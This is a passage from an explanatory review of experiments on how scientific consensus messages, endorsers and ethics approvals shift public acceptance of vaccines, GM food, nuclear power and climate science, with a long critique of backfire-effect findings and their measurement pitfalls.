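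Larger experiments have been less encouraging. The Spanish messages changed beliefs about GM organisms but not about vaccines, perhaps because misperceptions about GM organisms were especially common in the sample, so there were more to correct.

Czarnek and Kossowska ran two experiments in Poland, in December 2021 and June 2022, when Covid-19 vaccines were freely available and more than 40% of the population remained unvaccinated. In the first, with 612 people, some participants read that 97% of medical scientists believe the vaccines are safe. The control group read that 97% of medical scientists consider oral hygiene essential for healthy teeth and gums. The vaccine message raised perceived consensus by nearly 10 points more than the control message. The researchers tested 12 effects on belief, worry and policy support. Ten were not significant, and the other two formed no consistent pattern.

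They had excluded people who found the message hard to believe from the first experiment, which should have made an effect easier to find. In the second experiment they kept those people in, raised the number of participants to 1,051, and added to the message that vaccines prevent severe illness. Perceived consensus again rose by about 10 points. Attitudes did not change, nor did unvaccinated people's intention to have a first dose or vaccinated people's intention to have a booster. The message irritated some participants, but that doesn't seem to explain why it failed.

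Timing is one possible reason. In another study with a Polish sample, from July 2021, shortly after vaccines became widely available, a consensus message had a small positive effect on people whose initial estimate of the consensus was not high. By the end of that year, most people had decided whether to get vaccinated. But timing can't be the whole answer, because another group of researchers sampled people both early and late in the pandemic, and both times news of experts' confidence improved attitudes to vaccination, even among people who thought the vaccine unsafe. Some of their messages reported experts' own vaccinations or plans to be vaccinated as well as their opinions. A Czech trial that recorded actual vaccinations suggests that information about practising doctors may also influence people more than information about medical scientists.

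### Nuclear power

Researchers have tested consensus messages on nuclear power much less often. In an American experiment published in 2026, 1,634 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated what percentage of a group supports expanding nuclear energy. The group was scientists for 687 of them, and supporters of either their own political party or the opposing one for the rest. Everyone then saw the actual percentage, made a second estimate, and rated nuclear energy on six scales, such as unsafe to safe and dirty to clean.

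People who read about scientists raised their estimates by 9 points more than the others, but their attitudes did not shift accordingly. The researchers' mediation analysis, which is meant to trace an effect through an intermediate step, linked the rise in estimates to a worse opinion of nuclear power and less trust in scientists. Yet in a simpler analysis of the whole sample, people whose estimates rose more had a better opinion of nuclear power.

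We can't tell from either analysis how the scientists' message affected attitudes, because every participant saw some consensus message. The comparison groups, such as people told what Republicans think, were not a neutral baseline, since news about participants' own party tended to lower their estimates of its support. The researchers also measured attitudes only once, after the message. The experiment is good evidence that people will revise their estimate of scientists' support for nuclear power, but it doesn't show whether their own attitudes change.

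The message was also weak. It used the figure of 65% from Pew's 2014 survey, which implies that about a third of scientists did not support more plants. Such a figure can push people away from a position if they expected more agreement. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025), researchers told people that 58.2% of experts agree on the question. About 95% of the 5,106 participants in the analysis already thought that such life probably or definitely exists. Afterwards, the share who said "definitely" fell from 61% to 56%, and average belief fell by 0.11 standard deviations. The average consensus message raises belief by about the same amount.

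### Whether perceived consensus causes belief

To test whether the change in estimates is what changes belief, researchers usually run a mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of a message on belief into two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c'$$

Here *a* is the number of points that the message adds to a person's estimate of the consensus, and *b* is the extra belief associated with each additional point among people who read the same message. Their product is the indirect effect, the part of the message's effect on belief that supposedly works through perceived consensus, and *c′* is the rest of that effect. The gateway belief model's weak point is that random assignment supports a causal interpretation of *a* but not of *b*.

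For climate change, Kerr and Wilson calculated an indirect effect of 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, but the group that read the 97% message ended only 0.03 points above the control group. If both numbers are right, the message must also have lowered belief by about 0.13 points in some other way, which is possible but not something the model predicts. Alternatively, people with a high opinion of climate science may have given higher second estimates and also held stronger beliefs, whatever they had read. On GM food the two numbers were close (0.39 and 0.35), so this problem doesn't arise.

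The argument over this method began with the 2015 experiment. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and two colleagues assigned 1,104 Americans to 11 groups. Ten groups read some version of the 97% message, and the eleventh read entertainment news. The researchers reported that raising people's estimates of scientific agreement increased their belief in climate change, which in turn increased their support for action. Kahan, whose own theory holds that people judge experts by their group's values, raised three objections.

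He first pointed out that the published averages for belief and support combined people who had read the message with people who had not. When he separated the two groups, support for action had risen only 2 points more on a 101-point scale among those who read the message, and belief that the climate is changing had risen 2.5 points more. Neither difference was significant. He calculated that the data were 9 times more consistent with the message having no effect on support than with it having one.

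Kahan's second objection was that the statistical model linked the message directly only to perceived consensus. The later links were therefore correlations within the whole sample, and would have been there even if the message had done nothing. He also criticised the question about human causes because it asked people to assume that climate change is happening, so nobody could tell from the answers whether people who denied this had changed their minds.

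In their reply, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach said that a mediation analysis doesn't require a significant total effect. Effects get smaller along the chain, so a study can have enough participants to detect the indirect effect but too few to detect the total effect. They also argued that Kahan had relied too much on answers given after the message, when he could have compared how much each person changed. On that comparison, people who read the message changed significantly more than the control group on human causation and worry. The other differences were hard to detect because the control group had only 115 people, compared with 989 in the message groups. They had included the missing arrows at first, but removed them after finding that the message had no further effect on the other variables once perceived consensus was in the model.

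They then pointed to the large American replication, which split 6,301 people almost equally between a message group and a control group. Every outcome shifted significantly. Kahan regarded such large samples as a way of making trivial effects significant. *The Gateway Belief Model*, the full account of the replication, also reports support for the mediation hypotheses.

The replication largely establishes that a consensus message has a small effect on beliefs about climate change. It doesn't establish whether the message has this effect by changing perceived consensus, because the method still relies on *b*. Landrum and Slater review both sides and describe the influence of consensus messages on public opinion as hotly debated.

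The Polish vaccine research is the best check on *b*, because Czarnek and Kossowska first measured the correlation and then tried to reproduce it by experiment. In a survey of 699 people, perceived consensus and belief in the vaccines' effectiveness had a correlation of 0.69. If perceived consensus caused that belief, a 10-point rise in it should have raised belief by about 0.3 points on their five-point scale. In the later experiment, the message raised perceived consensus by 10 points, but among people questioned before and after it, belief changed by only 0.01 points relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.05. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a 0.3-point effect. The more likely explanation for the correlation is that people who think well of vaccines assume that medical scientists do too.

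The same experiment also shows how the method can mislead. Among people questioned only after the message, the mediation analysis found indirect effects on belief, worry and support, although the message had no significant total effect on any of them. These indirect effects disappeared among people questioned both before and after. This supports van der Linden's practice of analysing changes within each person and weakens the evidence from studies that measured beliefs only once, such as Kerr and Wilson's. Overall, perceived consensus probably has some influence on belief when people have not made up their minds about a subject, such as GM food in Spain. That influence is much weaker than the correlations in surveys suggest, and for Covid-19 vaccines in Poland it was close to zero.

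### How long the effects last

Almost all the figures above come from questions that people answered within minutes of seeing the message. In *Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) resurveyed their participants and found that 40% of the message's original effect on perceived consensus remained after 26 days. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it halved about every 20 days. More of it remained among people who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change. The first survey had 6,301 American adults, the same number as the gateway replication, so the two studies probably share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

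The effect of the Polish message about Covid-19 vaccines faded at a similar pace, from about 9 points immediately after reading to about 6 a week later. Effects on belief start much smaller, so they can become too small for a survey to detect even sooner. In an American experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), which Kahan describes, a consensus message made people think it more likely that humans are causing climate change. Six months later, their answers no longer differed significantly from those they had given before reading it.

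A campaign can repeat its message, while a single experiment usually delivers it once. Većkalov and colleagues expect each repetition to add less than the one before, because people who have absorbed the figure have less to correct. They also cite evidence that repetition helps people who have come across contradictory claims in the meantime. People normally encounter such claims when a vaccine or GM product has active opponents.

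Researchers have only begun to test these messages in ordinary conversation. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested a script that research assistants read to 158 American residents during brief talks on their doorsteps. The title indicates that beliefs shifted, but if half of the residents heard the consensus message, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. An effect that large is realistic for perceived consensus, but it is nearly four times the pooled effect on personal belief. If the shift was in personal belief, the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

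## Experiments that vary who gives the endorsement

A consensus message attributes a claim to an unnamed group of scientists. In other experiments, researchers keep the claim the same and change who endorses it, which lets them measure how much the endorser matters. Most of the recent experiments of this kind concern Covid-19 vaccines. The vaccines were not yet available in the US for most of 2020, so researchers could ask people about a product that none of them had already accepted or refused.

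### How the designs separate the endorser from the message

In source-cue experiments like Hovland and Weiss's, people read the same text under different names. Comparing the groups shows which name is more persuasive, but without a group that sees no endorser, researchers can't tell whether one name raised acceptance or the other lowered it.

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, asked 1,971 American adults to choose between two hypothetical vaccines, or to take neither, and repeated the exercise five times with new pairs. Each vaccine had random values on seven features, including its efficacy, its side effects, its country of origin and who recommended it. The four possible recommenders were the CDC, the World Health Organization (WHO), Donald Trump,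 who was then president, and Joe Biden, his opponent. For each feature the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect. For the CDC this is

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{CDC recommends}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{Trump recommends})$$

averaged over all combinations of the other six features. Because the values were random, vaccines with the CDC's recommendation were on average no safer or more effective than vaccines with Trump's, so the subtraction isolates the recommender.

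### Health agencies against politicians

Participants picked any given vaccine about 39% of the time. The features changed that chance as follows:

| Change in the vaccine's description | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 90% effective, not 50% | +16 points |
| CDC recommends it, not Trump | +9 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000, not 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
| WHO recommends it, not Trump | +6 |
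| Protection lasts five years, not one | +5 |
| Biden recommends it, not Trump | +2 (not significant) |
| Emergency authorisation, not full approval by the regulator | −3 |
| Developed in China, not the US | −13 |

The CDC's endorsement increased acceptance at least as much as a hundredfold reduction in severe side effects did. This may reflect people's difficulty in telling two tiny risks apart as much as their respect for the CDC. The experiment also measured the effect of an endorsement on people who already knew the efficacy and side effects. In ordinary life, people seldom know those figures and may rely on an endorsement instead.

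Every vaccine in this experiment had a recommender, so the 9-point difference could mean that the CDC's endorsement raised acceptance or that Trump's lowered it. Daziano (2022), in *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines*, ran a similar experiment with 2,723 Americans. It included the supporting health agency as a feature of each vaccine, and the agency significantly affected people's choices. Price was also a feature, which lets researchers express the value of any other feature in dollars.

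Scott Bokemper and colleagues at Yale instead tested whether the date of an approval affects how people receive it. Cummings (2020), in *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows*, describes their two survey experiments. In one, participants considered a vaccine approved a week before the November 2020 presidential election, a week after it, or in mid-December. People were 4.2 percentage points less likely to say they would get vaccinated within three months if approval came a week before the election rather than a week after, a relative fall of 14%. Among Democrats the fall was 8.2 points, or 25%. Moving the approval from November to December added only 1.7 points, so fear of haste explains little of the pre-election drop. More likely, people suspected that the government had pressed for approval in time for the vote, and thought a board under such pressure would approve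 an unsafe vaccine more often.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the date constant and varied statements by Trump, by Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and by Anthony Fauci, a leading US expert on infectious diseases. Fauci's endorsement raised willingness to be vaccinated by 14.1 points compared with Trump's. Trump's support raised Republicans' confidence about as much as Fauci's did but sharply lowered Democrats'. Pelosi influenced almost nobody except Democrats. Every political group was more willing when Fauci supported the vaccine than when he opposed it, but the difference was four times as large among Democrats as among Republicans. When Trump and Pelosi both endorsed the vaccine instead of contradicting each other, the gain was between a third and a half of Fauci's.

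### Experts and politicians against no endorser at all

The best evidence on whether experts' endorsements raise acceptance or politicians' endorsements lower it comes from a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked 14,946 Americans in October 2020 how likely they would be to take a free, fast-tracked vaccine. Seven groups read that a particular person or organisation had endorsed it, and a control group was told of no endorsement. About 65% of the control group said they were likely to take it. The table shows how much each endorsement changed that share, with a breakdown by party from the *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information*.

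| Endorser | Everyone | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauci "and other scientific sources" | +5.5 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| Your pharmacy | +3.9 | +0.8 | +6.3 |
| Your health insurer | +3.3 | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| Your own doctor | +2.4 | −3.8 | +0.3 |
| Trump and Fauci together | −3.5 | −10.3 | +4.8 |
| A religious leader | −4.7 | −13.4 | +7.1 |
| Trump | −9.2 | −27.2 | +14.7 |

The margin of error is about 5 points either way for all respondents and about 9 for each party group. In the first column, only the effects of Fauci and Trump are statistically significant.

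The gap between the effects of Fauci's and Trump's endorsements is 14.7 points, almost the same as in the Yale experiment. Comparison with the control group shows that only about 5 of those points came from Fauci, and the rest came from people whom Trump put off. Hovland and Weiss had suspected something similar about *Pravda* in 1951. A campaign can therefore lose more by choosing a divisive endorser than it gains by choosing a good one. Adding Trump to Fauci's endorsement turned a gain of 5.5 points into a loss of 3.5, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

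The weak result for people's own doctors is surprising, because 86% of Americans in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania were confident that their primary health care provider gives trustworthy information, more than for any other source. Perhaps most participants already assumed that their doctor would recommend an approved vaccine, so they learned nothing from reading it. The question also described the vaccine as "safe and effective" to every group, including the control group. Participants who accepted that description had little left to learn about safety from an endorser, so the experiment probably understates the effect of an endorsement when safety is in doubt.

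Baxter-King and colleagues also ran a simple source-cue test on a much larger scale. They asked Americans which indoor mask rule they preferred, and for half of them put the words "Following CDC recommendations" in front of the option the agency favoured. In June 2021, with 30,857 participants, the phrase raised support for that option from about 24% to 30%. By September the CDC had changed its advice, and the phrase, now attached to a different option, raised support for it from 68% to 69.5%. Democrats and Republicans moved by the same amount both times. An agency's name can therefore modestly influence supporters of both parties, even when they disagree sharply about the policy.

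### Endorsers from one's own side

If a shared political identity makes an endorser persuasive, Republican leaders should be able to persuade unvaccinated Republicans. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Pink, Chu and colleagues showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either a vaccine endorsement by Republican leaders, one by Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement.

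*Effects of Political versus Expert Messaging on Vaccination Intentions of Trump Voters* reports an experiment that compared a politician with an expert among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 1.85 times as likely as the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they would get fully vaccinated (interval 1.01 to 3.40). For those who watched a public health expert, the ratio was 1.14 (interval 0.61 to 2.12), which is indistinguishable from no effect. The two intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish that Trump was the better messenger.

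The Los Angeles team repeated their endorsement experiment in spring 2021 with 7,249 unvaccinated people, and this time no endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated. Biden's endorsement lowered intentions by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9. Endorsements from Trump, Fauci, the basketball player LeBron James and the news presenter Jorge Ramos had smaller negative effects that were not significant. The researchers suggest that the Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have felt little loyalty to their party, or that people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

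The results may partly reflect chance differences in the control group. All eight endorsement groups were compared with the same control group of about 790 people, and if that group was by chance unusually keen on vaccination, every endorsement would look less effective than it was. The results for Biden and Obama are probably too large to be due to this alone. The result for Trump doesn't contradict Pink and colleagues, because the margin of error for strong Republicans was about 14 points, wide enough to include a gain of 6.

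Timing also changes who is left to persuade. In another randomised trial from April 2021, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, the evidence that Trump was especially effective with conservatives was mixed, and there was a hint that Fauci was especially unconvincing to them. By then half of American adults had been vaccinated, so the people who remained were more reluctant than the public of 2020, and the argument over vaccines had hardened. (Other researchers tested Trump's endorsement in a field trial that counted actual vaccinations.)

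Political leaders can also reduce acceptance. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts*, a review, describes an experiment after the 2016 election in which 316 people read either anti-vaccine tweets by Trump or his tweets about golf. The anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines.

### An endorser's standing changes

These results depend on what people thought of each endorser at the time. In February 2026, 54% of Americans were confident that Fauci had provided trustworthy information while in office, according to the Annenberg survey. By August 2026 the public was evenly split, as Medical Economics (2026) reports, and 30% had no confidence in him at all. His endorsement may therefore no longer add 5 points.

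Trust in the CDC has fallen too, and people distinguish between an agency's scientists and its leaders. In the Annenberg survey, 67% had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Confidence in medical associations was higher, at 77% for the American Academy of Pediatrics and 73% for the American Medical Association (AMA). A recommendation "from the CDC" could mean either the scientists or the leaders, and an experiment that varied only which group it named would probably find different effects.

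*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes an attempt to use advertisements to get followers of health misinformation on X to follow better sources. Few responded. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or science. Respondents were more likely to say that the CDC's account did not match their interests, while they were unwilling to click on the other account, run by health communicators called Those Nerdy Girls, because they had never heard of it. Campaigners who choose an endorser to avoid the drawbacks of a government agency may end up with one their audience does not recognise.

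The findings on Covid-19 vaccines may not carry over to GM food or nuclear power. In 2020, people were judging a new product during an emergency and an election. People have had decades to form opinions about GM food and nuclear power, and companies are more visible among the advocates of these technologies. But in the 2011 experiment on cultural cognition, people's values influenced whom they accepted as an expert on nuclear waste, so an endorser who persuades one audience may fail to persuade another on nuclear power too.

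### When experts disagree in public

The arithmetic is the same as for a board that reverses itself. One selective board's refusal outweighs another's approval, so a person who started out 40% sure that the technology is safe ends up only about 13% sure. When more boards approve, the effect of one refusal depends on whether the reader thinks the boards decided independently. Suppose nine such boards approve and one refuses. A reader who thinks all ten decided independently should be more than 99% sure that the technology is safe. A reader who thinks the nine copied each other should count them as one approval, and ends up at 13%. The dissenter's reputation also matters. An objection from a habitual critic, who objects to half of all safe technologies and 70% of unsafe ones, carries little information. Even against a single approval, it lowers belief only from 68% to 60%.

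Journalists can mislead readers by giving each side equal space, because a story that quotes one scientist in favour and one against doesn't show how many other scientists hold each view. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave people news articles about the claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than those who read only the evidence against a link. Giving readers the true numbers doesn't entirely solve the problem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants exactly how many experts took each side of a question. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely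 agreed from questions on which they were split.

Visible dissent can cancel a consensus message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and two colleagues reported that a message about the 97% scientific consensus raised Americans' estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points, while a petition claiming signatures from more than 31,000 doubting scientists lowered them by about 9. People who saw both ended up roughly where they had started. These figures are for perceived consensus, and the effect on people's own acceptance is probably much smaller. However, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental regulation.

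In November 2025 the CDC removed a statement from its website that there is no link between vaccines and autism, and wrote instead that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of one. Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested the effect of this change in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Unlike the usual source-cue experiment, this one kept the endorser the same and varied the verdict.

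People who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get them, and trusted the CDC less. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that they were also more inclined to accept conspiracy theories and selective use of research. According to Nautilus's *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the effects did not depend on political affiliation.

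Democrats responded like Republicans, even though a reader who blamed the revision on the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had reason to ignore it. Many participants may not have known how the revision came about. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center days after the change, half of Americans were unsure what the CDC's website said about vaccines and autism, and only 20% picked the right statement. The new text also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, which could have lowered trust in the agency by itself.

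Pollsters have also asked people whom they would believe if the experts disagreed. The answers in February 2026 were:

| Disagreement | Would accept the professional or scientific body | Would accept the government agency | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics against the CDC, on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | 42% | 11% | 16% | 32% |
| AMA against the CDC, on the safety of a vaccine | 34% | 15% | 17% | 34% |
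| National Academy of Sciences against the Environmental Protection Agency, on the causes of climate change | 30% | 14% | 20% | 36% |

In each comparison, more people would follow the professional or scientific body, but about half of the public would follow neither side or doesn't know. In the November 2025 survey, Republicans also preferred the AMA to the CDC (31% to 13%), though 32% would have rejected both. Adults under 30 were the only age group to lean towards the CDC (24% to 19%), and the gap was not significant. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, so their answers are weaker evidence than an experiment. They do suggest that open conflict between expert bodies does more harm than the difference in their popularity implies, because it leaves many people without advice they would accept.

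### Ethics boards

None of the experiments described so far included an ethics board, and direct tests of how such boards influence the public seem to be few. In such a test, researchers would describe a contested project, such as editing the genes of human embryos, and tell a random subset of participants that an ethics board had approved it. The same design would suit human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers), gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI systems. How much an ethics board's approval shifts acceptance will remain largely unknown until such experiments are common.

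The religious leader in the Los Angeles study was the closest to a moral authority among the endorsers in the vaccine experiments. That endorsement lowered strong Democrats' vaccination intentions by about 13 points and may have raised strong Republicans' by about 7. An unnamed religious leader differs greatly from a committee of doctors, lawyers and lay members, but the value-similarity account of trust would predict this pattern for any moral endorser.

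Some experiments show that moral advice can influence people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave Americans advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them whether it was right. The advice swayed their answers, even when they knew it came from ChatGPT. The dilemma was abstract and most participants had nothing at stake, so a resident facing the release of gene-drive mosquitoes may be much harder to sway.

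Moral clearance should work differently from a safety finding because the two answer different doubts. In the simple formula for acceptance, a safety endorsement raises only *p*, the chance of safety, while an ethics board's approval might reduce *C*, the moral cost. Take again the person with a moral cost of 0.5, whom the selective board's approval failed to win over, and suppose, generously, that an ethics board's approval removes their moral objection entirely. The person accepts the technology if the total is above zero:

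| | No ethics approval | Ethics approval |
|---|---|---|
| No safety endorsement | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Safety endorsement | −0.46 | +0.04 |

Neither endorsement alone is enough to change acceptance, but the two together are just enough. An experimenter who tested only ethics approval would find no change and might wrongly conclude that it is useless. The proper test therefore needs four groups, one for each cell of the table.

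It is doubtful that an ethics committee's approval removes the objection. Many people would not accept that a committee knows more than they do about right and wrong, and may regard its verdict as one more opinion. The effect of approval also depends on what the committee examined. In a human challenge trial, it can address the most obvious objection by checking that the volunteers consented, but it has no comparable check for people who live where a gene drive spreads.

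Ethics approval could even reduce acceptance. Uncontroversial products don't usually go before an ethics committee, so news of a review may alert people to a moral problem they had not considered. In the formula, *C* would rise for people who had started at zero. Acceptance could also rise for the wrong reason, if readers took moral clearance as proof of safety. An experimenter could detect this by asking people to rate the project's safety and its moral acceptability separately. If ethics approval raised the safety rating as much as the moral one, people would be treating it as proof of safety.

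## Tests for backfire

Campaigners would say an endorsement had backfired if news of an ethics review made people more uneasy about a project. They also use "backfire" for several other outcomes, and people who warn against endorsements often cite evidence about one outcome to predict another.

### Four outcomes that share a name

- Reversal: people's belief or support moves away from the message. A parent reads that vaccines do not cause autism and ends up surer that they do.
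- Damage to the endorser: people think less of whoever spoke, whether or not they change their minds about the technology.
- Hardening among a minority: the average moves as intended, but some people become more opposed.
- Harm to the unendorsed: people lose confidence in products or organisations that lack the endorsement.

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, count a correction as backfiring only if belief in the false claim ends up higher than before, or higher than among people who saw no correction. A correction that has no effect doesn't count, nor does one that improves people's beliefs only temporarily.

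The right response depends on the kind of backfire. If endorsements commonly reduced acceptance, health agencies would often do better to say nothing. An agency worried about its reputation can ask someone else to speak. Hardened opposition among a few people may be acceptable if the endorsement persuades many others, and harm to unendorsed products is desirable if those products are worse.

### The experiments that started the worry

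Most tests for backfire involve corrections of false claims. Endorsements are similar, since reassurance about a contested technology usually contradicts something its opponents have said.

Worry about backfire spread with Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 the two political scientists gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story about a speech by President George W. Bush. The speech could give readers the impression that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. For some students, chosen at random, the story also described the official Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles. Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 22% of those who read no correction and 13% of those who read one agreed that Iraq had had the weapons. Among the 33 conservatives, the correction raised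 agreement from 32% to 64%.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard enough against unwelcome news can end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with. But in groups this small, the conservatives' shift amounts to only four or five students. The statement they rated was also complicated, because agreeing meant accepting both that Iraq had the weapons and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion. A student who was already sure of the weapons, and then learned that nobody had found any, might reasonably think it more likely that he had hidden them.

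The researchers did not replicate the result in their second study. In spring 2006 they gave 197 students a simpler version, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Attributing the story to Fox News or to the *New York Times* made no significant difference. The correction backfired only among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem. The 2010 paper has nevertheless been cited over 4,000 times, according to the statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo, who examined it on their podcast *Normal Curves*.

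Two experiments extended the worry about backfire to vaccine messages. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to five groups. One group read evidence from the CDC's website that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. The others read about the dangers of the diseases the vaccine prevents, saw photographs of sick children, read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, or, as a control, read about feeding birds.

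No message raised parents' intention to vaccinate a future child. The correction weakened belief that vaccines cause autism, but among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, the share who were "very likely" to give a future child the MMR vaccine was 45% after the correction, compared with 70% in the control group. This difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers inferred that these parents gave up the autism argument but thought of other worries to defend their attitude. Two of the messages about disease also had unwelcome effects. The photographs strengthened belief in the autism link, and the mother's story made parents think serious side effects were more likely.

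Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found a similar pattern among 1,000 adults. In the quarter of the sample most worried about side effects, a correction reduced the share who believed that the flu vaccine can cause flu from 70% to 51%, but it also reduced the share likely to get vaccinated from 46% to 27%. Each group had about 80 worried people, so the second drop represents about 15 people.

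Neither vaccine experiment directly tested expert endorsement, because the researchers did not tell participants that the texts came from the CDC. They also recorded what people said they would do and could not check who was vaccinated.

### Larger tests

Haglin (2017) repeated the flu experiment with the same methods and questions and found no backfire, as she reported in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for backfire on a much larger scale, choosing heated issues where it seemed most likely. In an early version of their work, with 36 issues and 8,100 people, only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that a simpler wording removed that effect too. By publication in 2019, they had run five experiments with over 10,000 people and 52 issues, and none of the corrections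 had backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections worked on 85% of the issues for liberals and 83% for conservatives.

Nyhan and Reifler then ran an experiment with Porter and Wood that also found no backfire. Nyhan has since argued that the effect does not explain why political misperceptions last, and he refers readers to that argument in *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence* (2024), a note on his website.

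Other researchers proposed that a correction could backfire for a different reason: it repeats a myth, and people later mistake the familiar claim for a true one. This would matter for endorsements that begin by denying an accusation. The usual evidence was an unpublished experiment, which scholars cited for years as proof that a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine put people off vaccination. Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft of the study in an internet archive. In it, people who read the flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 3.2 out of 9, against 3.1 among people who had read nothing. They rated the vaccine's importance at 3 against 4, a difference that was not significant.

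Newer tests have found little evidence that corrections backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports an experiment that included a list of myths simply labelled as false, the format most likely to spread them. No format increased misconceptions, immediately or seven days later. People who have never heard a myth might be more vulnerable, because a correction introduces it to them. The first experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found a small backfire among such people, but across the whole series, people who read corrections of unfamiliar myths generally did not believe the myths more than people who had never seen them.

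### How false backfires arise

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer traced many reported backfires to poor measurement. Of the backfires they reviewed, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of single-question measures, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. A single question is unreliable because people who misread it or have no settled opinion may answer differently the next day.

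Noise does particular damage when researchers compare each person's answers before and after a message. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *x* is a person's first answer, *m* the group's average and *r* the correlation between first and second answers, then with no message at all

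$$\text{expected second answer} = m + r(x - m)$$

Suppose the average belief in a myth is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a participant answers 1, and a correction then lowers everyone's belief by one point. If the question is reliable (*r* = 0.85), the participant's expected answer when asked again is 1.6 without the correction and 0.6 with it. If the question is unreliable (*r* = 0.40), the expected answers are 3.4 and 2.4. In the second case the participant's belief seems to have risen from 1 to 2.4, even though the correction lowered it by one point. In a study of endorsements, the same error makes the technology's strongest initial supporters seem to have become less supportive.

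A test for backfire needs a control group that answers the questions twice without seeing the message being tested, which the 2026 nuclear experiment lacked. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* reports an experiment on medicinal cannabis in which people in all three groups, including those who read a control message, came to agree less that cannabis relieves chronic pain. Without the control group, the researchers could have concluded that the consensus message had backfired.

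Small subgroups are another source of error. Even if a message affects nobody, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant move in the wrong direction. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 40%. Almost all reported reversals of political belief come from subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study: conservatives in one, worried patients in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of the Republican politician Sarah Palin in a third. The MMR researchers, however, had predicted which parents would react badly.

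Dropout between surveys can also distort the results. Researchers may miss a real backfire if the people a message annoys leave, or find a false one if those it persuaded do. Nyhan and Reifler questioned their flu participants again a month later but drew no conclusions from the answers, because those most worried about side effects had been especially likely to drop out. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026), a preregistered study of fact-checks in South Africa, the United States and France during the 2024 Olympics, had a recruitment target of 1,500 people and analysed 606 for backfire, after excluding those who missed a survey or failed an attention check.

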